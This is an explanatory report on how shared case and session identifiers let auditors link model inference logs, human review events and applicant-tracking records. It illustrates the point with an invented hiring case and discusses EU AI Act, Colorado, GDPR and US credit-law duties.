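# Shared Identifiers for Auditing AI-Assisted Decisions: Linking Human Review, Model Outputs and Business Records

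## The records an AI-assisted decision leaves behind

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or organisation makes with the help of a model's output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Employers use these outputs to choose which job applicants to interview, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. A single decision usually passes through several computer systems, each with its own records. If someone later challenges the decision, an auditor (anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who checks how the decision came about) has to find the right entries in every system. The auditor uses them to establish what the systems showed, what people did and what they decided, and in what order. This work is called reconstruction. A shared identifier makes it much easier. It is a value, often a short string of letters and digits, that several systems write into their records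 so that an auditor can find and match the records of one decision.

A hiring decision, for example, can involve many systems. Most large employers store job applications and track their status in an applicant tracking system, and these systems increasingly include AI. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. Software first parses the CV, extracting structured facts from free text. It then converts the text into numbers that a computer can compare, scores each applicant against the job description, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

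Several organisations may be involved in those stages. One company may supply a general-purpose language model, a second may build that model into a recruitment product, and the employer uses the product. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that supplies the AI system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. Each of the three organisations may hold part of the record of a single rejection.

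### What a log is

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Each log entry describes one event, which can be anything observable that happens in a computer system. Organisations use logs to tune performance, record what users do and investigate attacks.

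*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes logging as the output of events for people to read and for debugging after the fact. Neither use requires a log to contain a full record of a decision about a person. The paper objects to the common practice of labelling one such stream "compliance" and treating it as an audit record. If every part of a system writes its own stream, no single stream records the whole decision.

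### Inference records

An inference is one run of a trained model on new input. The log entry for that run, called an inference record, contains the input or a reference to it, the output, the model version and the time. The provider may keep this record, since the model often runs on the provider's servers, or the deployer's software may write it when it calls the model.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out a common format for these entries. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software produces about its own operation, still marks the format as in development. Every entry must include the type of operation and the name of the model's provider. Recommended fields include an identifier for the response, the name of the model that answered and the number of tokens (fragments of words) that went in and out. The format also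 calls for a conversation identifier where one is available. Recording the text of the input and output is optional, with a warning that it is likely to contain sensitive information. An employer that records only the default fields could therefore have thousands of entries with token counts but no applicants' scores. The format also has no field for the job application or loan that the call was about.

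*AuditWeave* (2026) points out that model-monitoring platforms serve the people who run the model, who care about delay, cost, performance and drift (a gradual change in how the model behaves). Compliance staff need different information. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the AI Act, expects each entry to include the AI system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. It counts both missing fields and broken links between an entry and its input and output as defects.

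### Oversight events

An oversight event is a log entry recording an act of human review, such as opening, approving, overriding or escalating a model output. It is written by the software the reviewer works in, which may be part of the provider's product or belong to the employer. It is meant to show that a person took part. The AI Act requires logging and human oversight in separate articles. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act defines no format for a session of work with an AI agent.

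*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems made up of many AI agents, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. The record should include the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, also want organisations to document where people review, authorise or override AI output. However, their "workflow record" describes how a process works in general, whereas an oversight event describes one act in one case. An auditor who has only the workflow record knows that a recruiter was supposed to review the output, but not whether the recruiter did.

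Practice is often messier than either proposal. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Guda, 2026) describes identity checks for a consumer credit product before AI agents took over part of the work. Human reviewers moved between several systems and wrote unstructured notes. For some cases, but not all, the notes were enough to establish why a reviewer had recommended rejection.

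### Business records

A business record is the entry in an organisation's working system that shows the decision's outcome. In hiring, this is the applicant's status in the applicant tracking system, which recruiters use every day to see who is still being considered and at which stage.

Greenhouse, which sells such a system, documents what the record looks like. An application connects one candidate to one job. To reject it, a user has to choose a reason and may add notes. A sample record for Greenhouse's older interface contains ID numbers for the application and the candidate, the times of application and rejection, the reason and the status "rejected". A separate feed on the candidate's profile has an entry headed "Candidate Rejected", with its own ID number, the time, the reason and the user's name. That entry contains no reference to a model run.

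The way a record changes also reflects the needs of the business. If a recruiter reverses a rejection, Greenhouse returns the application to the stage it had reached and clears the earlier reason and notes. That suits a recruiter who wants to carry on with the candidate, but it removes from the application part of the evidence an auditor would need to understand the first decision.

### An invented hiring case

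In the following invented case, an employer has 40 applicants for vacancy R-77. It uses a ranking tool from an outside provider, a separate review screen for its recruiters, and an applicant tracking system.

In session S-310, the ranking tool ranks all 40 applicants. It gives application A-17 a score of 58 at 09:14:03. A recruiter opens A-17 at 09:20:10 and rejects it at 09:20:16, six seconds later. The applicant tracking system records the rejection at 09:21:00, but its clock runs 90 seconds slow, so the entry reads 09:19:30.

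Suppose first that each system numbers its own entries independently. Database designers call such a number a local key because it identifies an entry only within that system. The review log holds two events, shown here in one row.

| Log | Time in the entry | Local key | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference log | 09:14:03 | S-310, run 8841 | Model version 4.2; score 58 |
| Review log | 09:20:10 and 09:20:16 | Task 5526 | Recruiter opened the item, then rejected it |
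| Applicant tracking system | 09:19:30 | A-17 | Vacancy R-77; status "rejected" |

All three logs exist, and every entry is correct apart from the effects of the slow clock, but no value appears in more than one log. An auditor who starts from the rejected applicant can find A-17 in the applicant tracking system but can't link it with certainty to entries in the other logs. Session S-310 contains 40 runs and R-77 had 40 applicants, which may suggest that the session dealt with those applicants, but any of the runs could be the one for A-17.

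If the provider stored the text of each CV, the auditor might find the run by searching for the applicant's name, although two applicants can share a name and many logs leave the text out. Matching by time would be misleading here, because the rejection of A-17 is timestamped forty seconds before the recruiter opened anything. The auditor would likely conclude, wrongly, that software rejected the applicant without human review.

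More accurate clocks would help, but even perfect timestamps would not show which run belonged to which applicant, because the tool scored A-17 six minutes before the recruiter opened it and scored 39 others in the same session. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from eight other countries, recommends using one accurate and trustworthy time source across all systems. It separately recommends that log entries include a session or transaction identifier and, where possible, a unique event identifier to help match them.

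### The same entries with shared identifiers

Now suppose that the three systems had exchanged their identifiers along with the work. The times and the content stay as they were.

| Log | Time in the entry | Session | Case | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference log | 09:14:03 | S-310 | A-17 | Model version 4.2; score 58 |
| Review log | 09:20:10 and 09:20:16 | S-310 | A-17 | Recruiter opened the item, then rejected it |
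| Applicant tracking system | 09:19:30 | S-310 | A-17 | Vacancy R-77; status "rejected" |

The session identifier S-310 refers to one continuous period of work with an AI system, which may cover many people's cases. The case identifier A-17 refers to one matter to be decided, here a job application, and may span many sessions. Both are shared identifiers, but a search for S-310 alone would return the records of all 40 applicants.

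With A-17 in every log, the auditor can join the records, which means matching entries from different logs that hold the same identifier value. The auditor takes A-17 from the applicant tracking system, finds every entry with that value in the review and inference logs, and puts the results side by side. The auditor doesn't have to guess from names or times which records belong together, but the identifiers must be identical, so an ordinary join will not match "A-17" with "a17".

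The two versions of the logs support different answers:

| Auditor's question | Local keys only | Shared identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employer reject A-17? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the tool give anyone a score of 58? | Yes | Yes |
| What score did A-17 receive, and from which model version? | Unknown | 58, from version 4.2 |
| Did a recruiter open A-17 before rejecting it? | Unknown | Yes, six seconds before |
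| Do the systems' clocks agree? | Unknown | No, they differ by at least 46 seconds |
| Did the score influence the recruiter? | Unknown | Unknown |

Joining the records shows that the clocks disagree. The recruiter's rejection is recorded at 09:20:16, but the applicant tracking system's entry for receiving it reads 09:19:30. Because the system cannot have received the rejection before the recruiter made it, the auditor can infer that the clocks differ by at least 46 seconds. The true error is 90 seconds, because the rejection took 44 seconds to arrive, but the auditor cannot determine that, or which clock is wrong, from these entries alone.

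The shared identifiers do not help answer the last question. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, make the general point that an audit trail can verify a sequence of events without showing that one event caused another. Joining the records also cannot supply missing content, so if the review log did not record whether the score was on the recruiter's screen, the auditor still cannot tell.

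### Logs that exist and logs that connect

An organisation can therefore keep logs without being able to connect them, as Guda and his co-authors found with the credit system they deployed. Ojewale and colleagues describe a related problem using a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. In many current deployments, they write, the information the bank's investigators would need is scattered across experiment trackers, software-release logs, configuration files and email threads. They propose recording technical events and human approvals in a common format with stable identifiers, so that an auditor can assemble one timeline from both.

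Each system has to pass the stable identifier to the next along with the work, which is called propagation. In the invented case, the applicant tracking system creates A-17 and sends it with the CV to the ranking tool. The ranking tool writes A-17 into the inference log and passes it on with the score, and the review screen then returns it with the rejection. If the ranking tool drops A-17, the score of 58 becomes an orphan record, which nobody can tie to the decision it belongs to.

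When systems belong to different companies, it can be hard to decide who is responsible for passing shared identifiers between them. For AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging and that deployers configure and protect it. When several agents work together, it recommends that whoever operates the software coordinating them keep their audit trails coherent across organisations.

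Some commercial products can already store a second identifier. Merge, a company that connects other firms' software to many hiring systems, documents its format for job applications in *The Application object*. The format has one field for Merge's own identifier and another, "remote_id", for the identifier in the original system. The second field is optional, and when it is empty, Merge's copy of the application has only Merge's identifier.

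## What auditors must establish and what the law requires

An auditor has to answer six questions to reconstruct one rejection. The table shows which record to use for each question and what else the auditor needs.

| Question | Record | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which output did the tool produce? | Inference record | A way to tell which applicant it was about |
| Which version produced it? | Inference record | The provider's list of changes between versions |
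| Who saw it? | Oversight event | Evidence that the screen displayed the output |
| Did it influence the outcome? | No single record | Output, review and outcome side by side |
| Could a person depart from it, and did they? | Oversight event and business record | The tool's recommendation and the reviewer's permissions |
| What reason did the applicant receive? | Business record | A copy of the message to the applicant |

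A single entry can hold the tool's output and version, but the auditor can only tell whether the reviewer departed from that output by comparing records. In the invented case, application A-17 scored 58 and the recruiter rejected it. The recruiter followed the tool if it recommended rejecting everyone below 60, but overruled it if it recommended interviewing everyone above 50. The auditor therefore needs the tool's cut-off as well as the score and the outcome. Whether the recruiter was free to disagree also depends on training and workload, which these logs rarely cover.

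Influence is harder to establish, because a recruiter who followed the score might have made the same decision without it. Colorado law deals with this by presuming that the score mattered and letting the employer rebut the presumption, while the EU's highest court has considered how heavily decision makers rely on a score.

The reason for rejecting an applicant can also be hard to establish. A recruiter may pick one reason from a list in the applicant tracking system and give another in the rejection email.

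### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Hiring tools already on the market by then generally must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

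Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the "traceability of the functioning" of the system suits its purpose. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The article does not mention a shared identifier or tracing a decision about one person.

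Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. This links each use of the system to the people who checked it. The Act has no equivalent list for hiring systems.

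The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, says that providers must use their risk assessment and the system's purpose to decide what to log. It recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that engineers can retrace how they built a model. It does not suggest an identifier for the case that an output concerned. The guide says that a draft standard on AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, is expected to give more concrete guidance.

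Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep, for at least six months, the automatically generated logs under their control. Neither article requires the two sets to share an identifier. If the provider holds the inference log and the employer holds the record of the rejection, both could keep everything the articles require and still be unable to connect the two records.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer could report, without identifying any particular run, that a tool seems to mark down CVs from one university, but the provider could investigate more easily if the employer supplied identifiers for the affected applications.

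Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, an overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse it. The article does not require the system to record whether the overseer did any of this, so a tool could have a working override button without recording who pressed it.

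Article 86 comes closest to a duty about an individual case. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer could describe the procedure in general terms without consulting any log, but to explain the main elements of the decision on A-17, it would need to know what happened to A-17, even if the provider holds the score.

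### A checklist for recruitment systems

Punzi and colleagues have turned these articles into a toolkit called HR-RAI (High Risk – Responsible Artificial Intelligence), which they developed with software and compliance staff at a bank. The toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation a provider must prepare. Each question's number gives its place in the Act, so 13.3.b.18 is the eighteenth question on Article 13(3)(b).

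Some of the questions go into more detail than the Act about individual decisions. Question 12.1.4 covers reconstructing chains of events, 12.1.5 covers recording calls to outside models, and 14.4.d.7 covers tracing overrides. Question 14.4.d.7 builds on Article 14's requirement that a person be able to override an output by also covering evidence that someone did.

The paper also works through one function of a hiring system, calculating a candidate's matching score, and suggests evidence that a provider could collect. For logging, it suggests mechanisms that capture inputs, outputs and metadata, among other evidence. Another question is whether the provider has identified events in third-party systems that could cause errors. One example is an update that changes an outside model's behaviour, which matters to an auditor who wants to know which version scored an applicant. If the recruitment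 product stays at version 4.2 while its underlying model changes, the product's version number no longer identifies what produced the score.

A provider that builds on another company's model may be unable to answer some of the questions. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model prepares detailed documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but only has to give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. The provider of the recruitment system remains responsible for that system's compliance. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The agreement could also cover identifiers, although the Act does not require this.

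HR-RAI has no legal force. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work, so there is not yet evidence that companies using it keep better records.

### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, including hiring. To qualify, a tool's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

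When a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how the applicant can request more information, including the tool's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output.

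The employer must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". Under the act, these may include version identifiers, lists of changes and documentation of steps to reduce risks, but there is no mention of a case identifier. Developers, whom the AI Act would call providers, must give deployers the information that deployers reasonably need to make the disclosures.

The state's Attorney General adopted rules under the act on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes their central provision, Rule 6.2. The rule presumes that an output materially influenced the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. If the recruiter saw a match score, the employer has to show that the score did not materially influence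 the decision. The presumption concerns whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

To rebut it, the employer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. The evidence can show that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
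- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer's decision was inconsistent with the output also counts. According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, the earlier August draft of the rules presumed influence only if the output was also consistent with the final outcome. In the adopted version, as Staney describes it, the employer must raise any inconsistency itself. To do that, it needs to match outputs with outcomes.

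Staney also gives a hiring example in Rule 6.3. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

Under these rules, shared identifiers could help or hurt the employer in the invented case. The joined records show that the recruiter rejected A-17 six seconds after opening it, which is little time for an independent review. The employer might be able to explain this, for instance if the recruiter had read the application in the applicant tracking system the day before. With only local keys, the auditor could not find the six-second review, but the employer could not use the review log as evidence either, so the presumption would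 stand unless the employer had other evidence.

The act and the rules set deadlines for dealing with a rejected applicant:

| What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Send the disclosure after the decision | 30 days |
| Complete the human review | 45 days |

AI may not assist in the human review. An employer that must trace each rejection by hand may struggle to meet these deadlines if many applicants write at once.

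Businesses objected to the presumption before the Attorney General adopted it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the October draft went beyond the statute and asked for a narrower presumption. The act expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions that clarify "materially influence", so the objection is stronger as a challenge to this presumption's breadth than to having a presumption at all.

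Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. If the Attorney General thinks a violation can be corrected, the company normally has 60 days to correct it before any lawsuit. This period does not protect companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly.

A court order has put enforcement on hold for now. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that the new act replaces. xAI and the Attorney General jointly asked for a stay, which the federal court granted on 27 April, the National Law Review reports. The new act made many of xAI's claims moot by removing the duties on algorithmic discrimination that the company had challenged. On 3 December 2026, Staney reported that enforcement would remain on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The Attorney General's rules were not yet final either.

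California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's regulations cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a tool can fall outside them if a recruiter properly reviews its output and other relevant information. Colorado's presumption starts when the recruiter looks at the output. In either state, an employer that relies on human review needs evidence that the review took place.

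### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to hiring. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

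In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited companies' ability to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the applicant's score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it without having made the decision, and the lender usually could not.

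The same gap can appear in hiring when an outside provider scores applicants and the employer rejects them. SCHUFA was about credit, and courts would have to consider how far it extends to a ranking tool, but the evidence might be similar. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. To find out whether recruiters follow a ranking that closely, an auditor would need to match scores with outcomes for many applicants, which would be straightforward if both logs included a shared case identifier.

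In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court further held that people subject to automated decisions can obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Handing over a mathematical formula is not enough. Employers may soon face more questions about these rules, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated action.

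### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US federal law does not generally require employers to explain rejections to applicants, but it does require lenders to. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

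Guda and colleagues trace how this duty applies to AI. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders using AI or complex models could not pick reasons from a sample form unless those reasons accurately reflected the factors they had relied on. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement it interpreted is in Regulation B itself, and amendments in 2026 left it unchanged.

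Their own use of AI agents for identity checks shows why accurate reasons can be hard to produce. One agent fetched documents, another drew conclusions from them, and a third component combined the results. To find out which document contributed to an outcome, the team had to record the messages between the agents and use those, rather than the model calls, as the main audit evidence. None of the agent software had a built-in way to record each decision that could support the notice to the customer.

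An internal audit also found that the agents had been using an outdated policy and had asked customers for extra verification they no longer needed. A lender in a similar position could accurately report the factor its system had used while still applying a rule it had abandoned. An auditor would need to know which version of the policy was used, as well as which version of the model.

### Whether the duties require linked records

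None of these laws mentions a shared identifier or makes the lack of one a violation in itself. They can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the duties imply that records must be linked. An employer cannot explain the main elements of a decision under Article 86, or rebut Colorado's presumption, without evidence about the particular case. A lender cannot be sure that its reasons are accurate unless it knows which factors the system scored for that applicant. *ComplianceAtlas* takes a similar view of logging. It counts a log as defective if its links to inputs or outputs are broken, or if it has no usable link to the system's version. Its developers, at the travel technology company Amadeus, mapped each type of defect to the Act, but their mapping is an engineering interpretation and does not bind a regulator or a court.

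On the other reading, organisations can meet the duties by other means. Article 12 is about tracing how a system functions, and a provider can detect many risks from overall patterns without knowing whose application each run concerned. The article's biometric list expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result. The EU's lawmakers did not extend that requirement to hiring, which counts against reading an unstated duty into the article. Colorado's record-keeping duty also lets the employer decide which records are reasonably necessary.

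There are also practical alternatives. A small employer might use one product that stores the score, the review and the rejection in a single entry, so there are no separate records to join. A hiring manager could write a short note on each candidate at the time of the decision, recording the score and the reasons for following or rejecting it. A lender could generate the reasons when it makes the decision and save them with the notice. An employer could also hide the scores from recruiters, although a tool that uses them to filter applications might still influence the outcome.

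The second reading fits the wording of the laws better. The first describes what many organisations will need in practice, particularly when a provider, a review screen and an applicant tracking system each hold part of the record. The alternatives work best when there are few applicants or few systems, but a manager's note may give the wrong score, and a saved reason may not match what the model did. An auditor cannot reliably check either without a link to the inference record.

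## Choosing what the identifier stands for

Before several systems can share an identifier, someone has to decide what it stands for. It could identify one request to the model, the chain of software calls that followed, a session of work, a job application or the applicant. A search will miss some of the decision's records if the identifier covers too little, and will also return records about other decisions if it covers too much.

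### Five possible scopes

| Identifier | What it joins correctly | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Log entries for one call to the model | A recruiter reviews the output after the call has ended |
| Trace | All the software calls in one chain | Work stops and later resumes in a new chain |
| Session | Everything in one continuous period of work | The session covers many applicants, or one application takes several sessions |
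| Case (one job application) | All the work on that application | The tool scores the application more than once |
| Person | All of one applicant's applications | The person applies for several jobs |

Request identifiers are most useful when software repeats an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. A transcript of its messages usually cannot show whether the payment tool ran twice or ran once and left two visible records. The design in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) gives every attempt its own identifier, so the log of an earlier successful call cannot be used as the record of a later call. A hiring tool that times out and scores an applicant again also needs a separate identifier for each attempt, because the recruiter may have seen only one of the two scores.

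A trace identifier covers more because each program passes it to the next one it calls. In the invented case, however, the ranking tool finished scoring A-17 six minutes before the recruiter opened it, and the recruiter's click would normally start a new trace.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, measured this kind of fragmentation by trying to recover all the events that belonged to one assignment in simulations of AI agents. When agents split an assignment into parallel subtasks, its events typically fell into 35 unconnected groups, and matching by trace recovered a median of 6% of them. When agents retried steps many times, the figures were 55 groups and 4%. Matching by time found far more of the events, but in the parallel workflow the logs were consistent with a median of 169 different groupings. They chose conditions that would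 expose these failures, so the percentages should not be used to predict how hiring software would perform.

Session identifiers have a different weakness, which is that they don't show which sessions belong to the same task. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a session, one continuous run of a coding agent, from a task, such as fixing a bug, which may take several sessions. They compared the log of the gateway that passes requests to the model with the transcript that the agent saves. By default, only the transcript has a session identifier, and neither source has a task identifier or a link to the finished code. Hiring software may well have a similar gap, since an AI tool can create its own session identifiers but has to get the application identifier from the employer's system.

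An identifier for the applicant would also persist across sessions, but it links too many records. Someone who applies for two jobs can receive two rejections for different reasons, and a search for that identifier would return the records of both.

### Forty applicants in one session

When an auditor joins two logs on a shared identifier, the database pairs every entry in one log with every entry in the other that has the same identifier. If an identifier appears *m* times in one log and *n* times in the other, the join produces *m* × *n* pairs for it.

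In session S-310, the ranking tool scored 40 applications. Suppose the recruiter decided on all of them in that session, creating one review event for each. Joining the scores to the reviews by session identifier alone gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs. Only 40 are correct, and the other 1,560 match one applicant's score with the decision on another. Joining the 40 applicant tracking system entries by session identifier as well gives 64,000 combinations, but still only 40 correct ones.

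Each combination of session and application appears once in each log, so joining on both gives the auditor 40 pairs, all correct.

The false pairs would also distort any statistics. Because the session join matches every score with every decision, rejected applicants would appear to have the same average score as those invited to interview, even if the recruiter had rejected exactly the 30 lowest scorers. An auditor checking how closely recruiters follow the ranking would conclude that they ignore it.

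### One application in three sessions

Suppose the employer considers A-17 three times. The tool scores it 58 in session S-310, 66 in a second session after the applicant corrects the CV, and 61 in a third after the employer changes the job description. The recruiter reviews each score in the session that produced it.

A search for S-310 finds one score and one review but misses the other four entries. A search for A-17 finds all six, but joining scores to reviews on A-17 alone matches each of the three scores with all three reviews, giving nine pairs, of which only three are correct. Joining on both identifiers removes the six incorrect pairs.

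Joining on both identifiers can still fail. If the recruiter reviews the score of 66 the next morning in a new session, the output and the review have different session identifiers, so the join finds no match. If the tool scores A-17 twice in one session and the recruiter reviews only one of the scores, the join returns two pairs and the auditor cannot tell which is right. The review event therefore needs to identify the particular output that the recruiter reviewed.

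### The same problem in process mining

Process mining is the study of workflows through event logs. Its traditional methods require every event to belong to exactly one case, so analysts must first choose a case notion (what counts as a case). This choice affects what the log appears to show.

*Object-Centric Process Mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) describes an employer with five vacancies, 100 applications, ten interviews and four hires. If an analyst treats each application as a case and includes the opening and closing of its vacancy, the log must contain 100 opening events and 100 closing events, although only five of each took place. Process miners call this duplication "convergence". If a recruiter rejects 12 applicants with one click, a log organised by application contains 12 rejections, and an auditor might count 12 human reviews instead of one.

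If the analyst instead treats each vacancy as a case, the applications and interviews of different people are mixed together in what looks like a random order, which is called divergence. Suppose the recruiter rejects A-17 and the tool then scores a late applicant for the same vacancy, R-77. The vacancy's history shows a rejection before a score, as if the recruiter had decided without waiting for the tool.

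Object-centric event logs avoid having to choose one case for each event. In the standard format, which Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023), in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*, define, an event can refer to any number of objects, such as applications, vacancies and recruiters. Each reference consists of an event, a role and an object. The rejection of A-17 could have these references:

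| Event | Role | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Application decided | A-17 |
| Rejection | Output reviewed | Run 8841 |
| Rejection | Decided by | Recruiter 12 |

If the recruiter had rejected 12 applicants at once, the log would contain one event with 12 applications attached. Objects can also refer to each other, so A-17 can refer to R-77 and each event doesn't need to repeat the vacancy. When an attribute changes, the format stores each value with its time, which would let an employer keep an earlier rejection and its reason after reversing the decision.

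When a log records several objects, an auditor still has to choose which of them to treat as the case. *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes* (Kumar, 2026) connects objects that appear in the same event and treats each connected group as one case. A recruiter who interviews for many vacancies would connect unrelated applicants, so the method leaves out shared resources of this kind before forming the groups. In a test on 1,000 events from an order-handling process, it sorted 114 orders into 40 cases. The largest case contained 11 orders connected by four shared packages.

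This grouping makes sense for shipping but would cause trouble in an audit of individual decisions. If one ranking event referred to all 40 applications, the method would merge them into a single case. Its test for shared resources also counts events that mention several objects of the same type, so it could miss a recruiter who handles many applications one at a time. Kumar tested the method on only one log and notes that it depends on an expert's description of the data. For an auditor examining a rejection, the application should remain the case, even if it shares many events with other applications.

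### A shared key or links between events

The simplest design writes one value, such as A-17, into every record about the application. This flat key groups the records but does not show which ones depended on others. In another design, each event stores the identifiers of the events it depended on, often called its parents. The review event for A-17 would store 8841, the number of the run that produced the score, and the entry in the applicant tracking system would store 5526, the number of the review. An auditor could then trace the rejection back to the review and then to the score.

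Without such links, an auditor may assume that each event resulted from the one before it. *AgentTriage* (2026), a system for diagnosing security problems in AI agents, accepts an event as a parent only if the records explicitly refer to it as one. If that parent is missing, the system keeps the broken reference visible instead of substituting the previous event. In the hiring case, if a review referred to run 8841 but the inference log had no such run, the auditor would know that a record was missing. With A-17 alone, the auditor would have no indication that the score had ever existed.

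One missing record can also break a chain of links. If the review event disappears, the rejection points to an entry that no longer exists, and the auditor cannot follow it to the score. A search for A-17 would still find the score, so the two designs work best together.

Guda and colleagues detect missing records in another way. Their design numbers the events within each case as it adds them to the audit log, so a later deletion leaves a gap. The numbering cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, and it would be harder to apply when three companies keep separate logs.

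*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) uses explicit links for people as well as software. Its format gives each human intervention an identifier, the name of whoever issued it, and a reference to the work it was meant to change. A recruiter's override could have the same fields, so the log would show which score the recruiter overrode.

### Who called what, and on whose authority

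An auditor may also need to know who authorised an AI agent's action. Delegation means giving an agent authority to act for a person or organisation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* explains that delegations form a different graph from the chain of software calls recorded in a trace, because one delegation can produce several traces, each of which can also contain work done under other delegations.

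Suppose a hiring manager authorises an agent to screen applicants for vacancy R-77. The agent scores some applicants in the morning and retries the failed attempts at night, which creates two traces under one authorisation. If the employer processes several vacancies in one overnight batch, a single trace could contain work that different managers authorised.

Mishra and Sharad prove that an auditor cannot generally tell from the calls which delegation each one belonged to. In their example, one agent takes six actions under two delegations. The log records each action's tool, resource and trace, but not its delegation. There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide the six actions between the two delegations so that each has at least one. All 62 would produce the same log, so no analysis of it could identify the right one.

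The proof assumes that nothing else in the log reveals the delegation. If the log recorded the vacancy for every action, and each manager were responsible for one vacancy, the auditor could work out who had authorised each action. A flat delegation identifier may still not be enough if the agent passes part of the work to another agent. The new delegation needs a link to its parent, so that a search for the manager's authorisation also finds what the second agent did.

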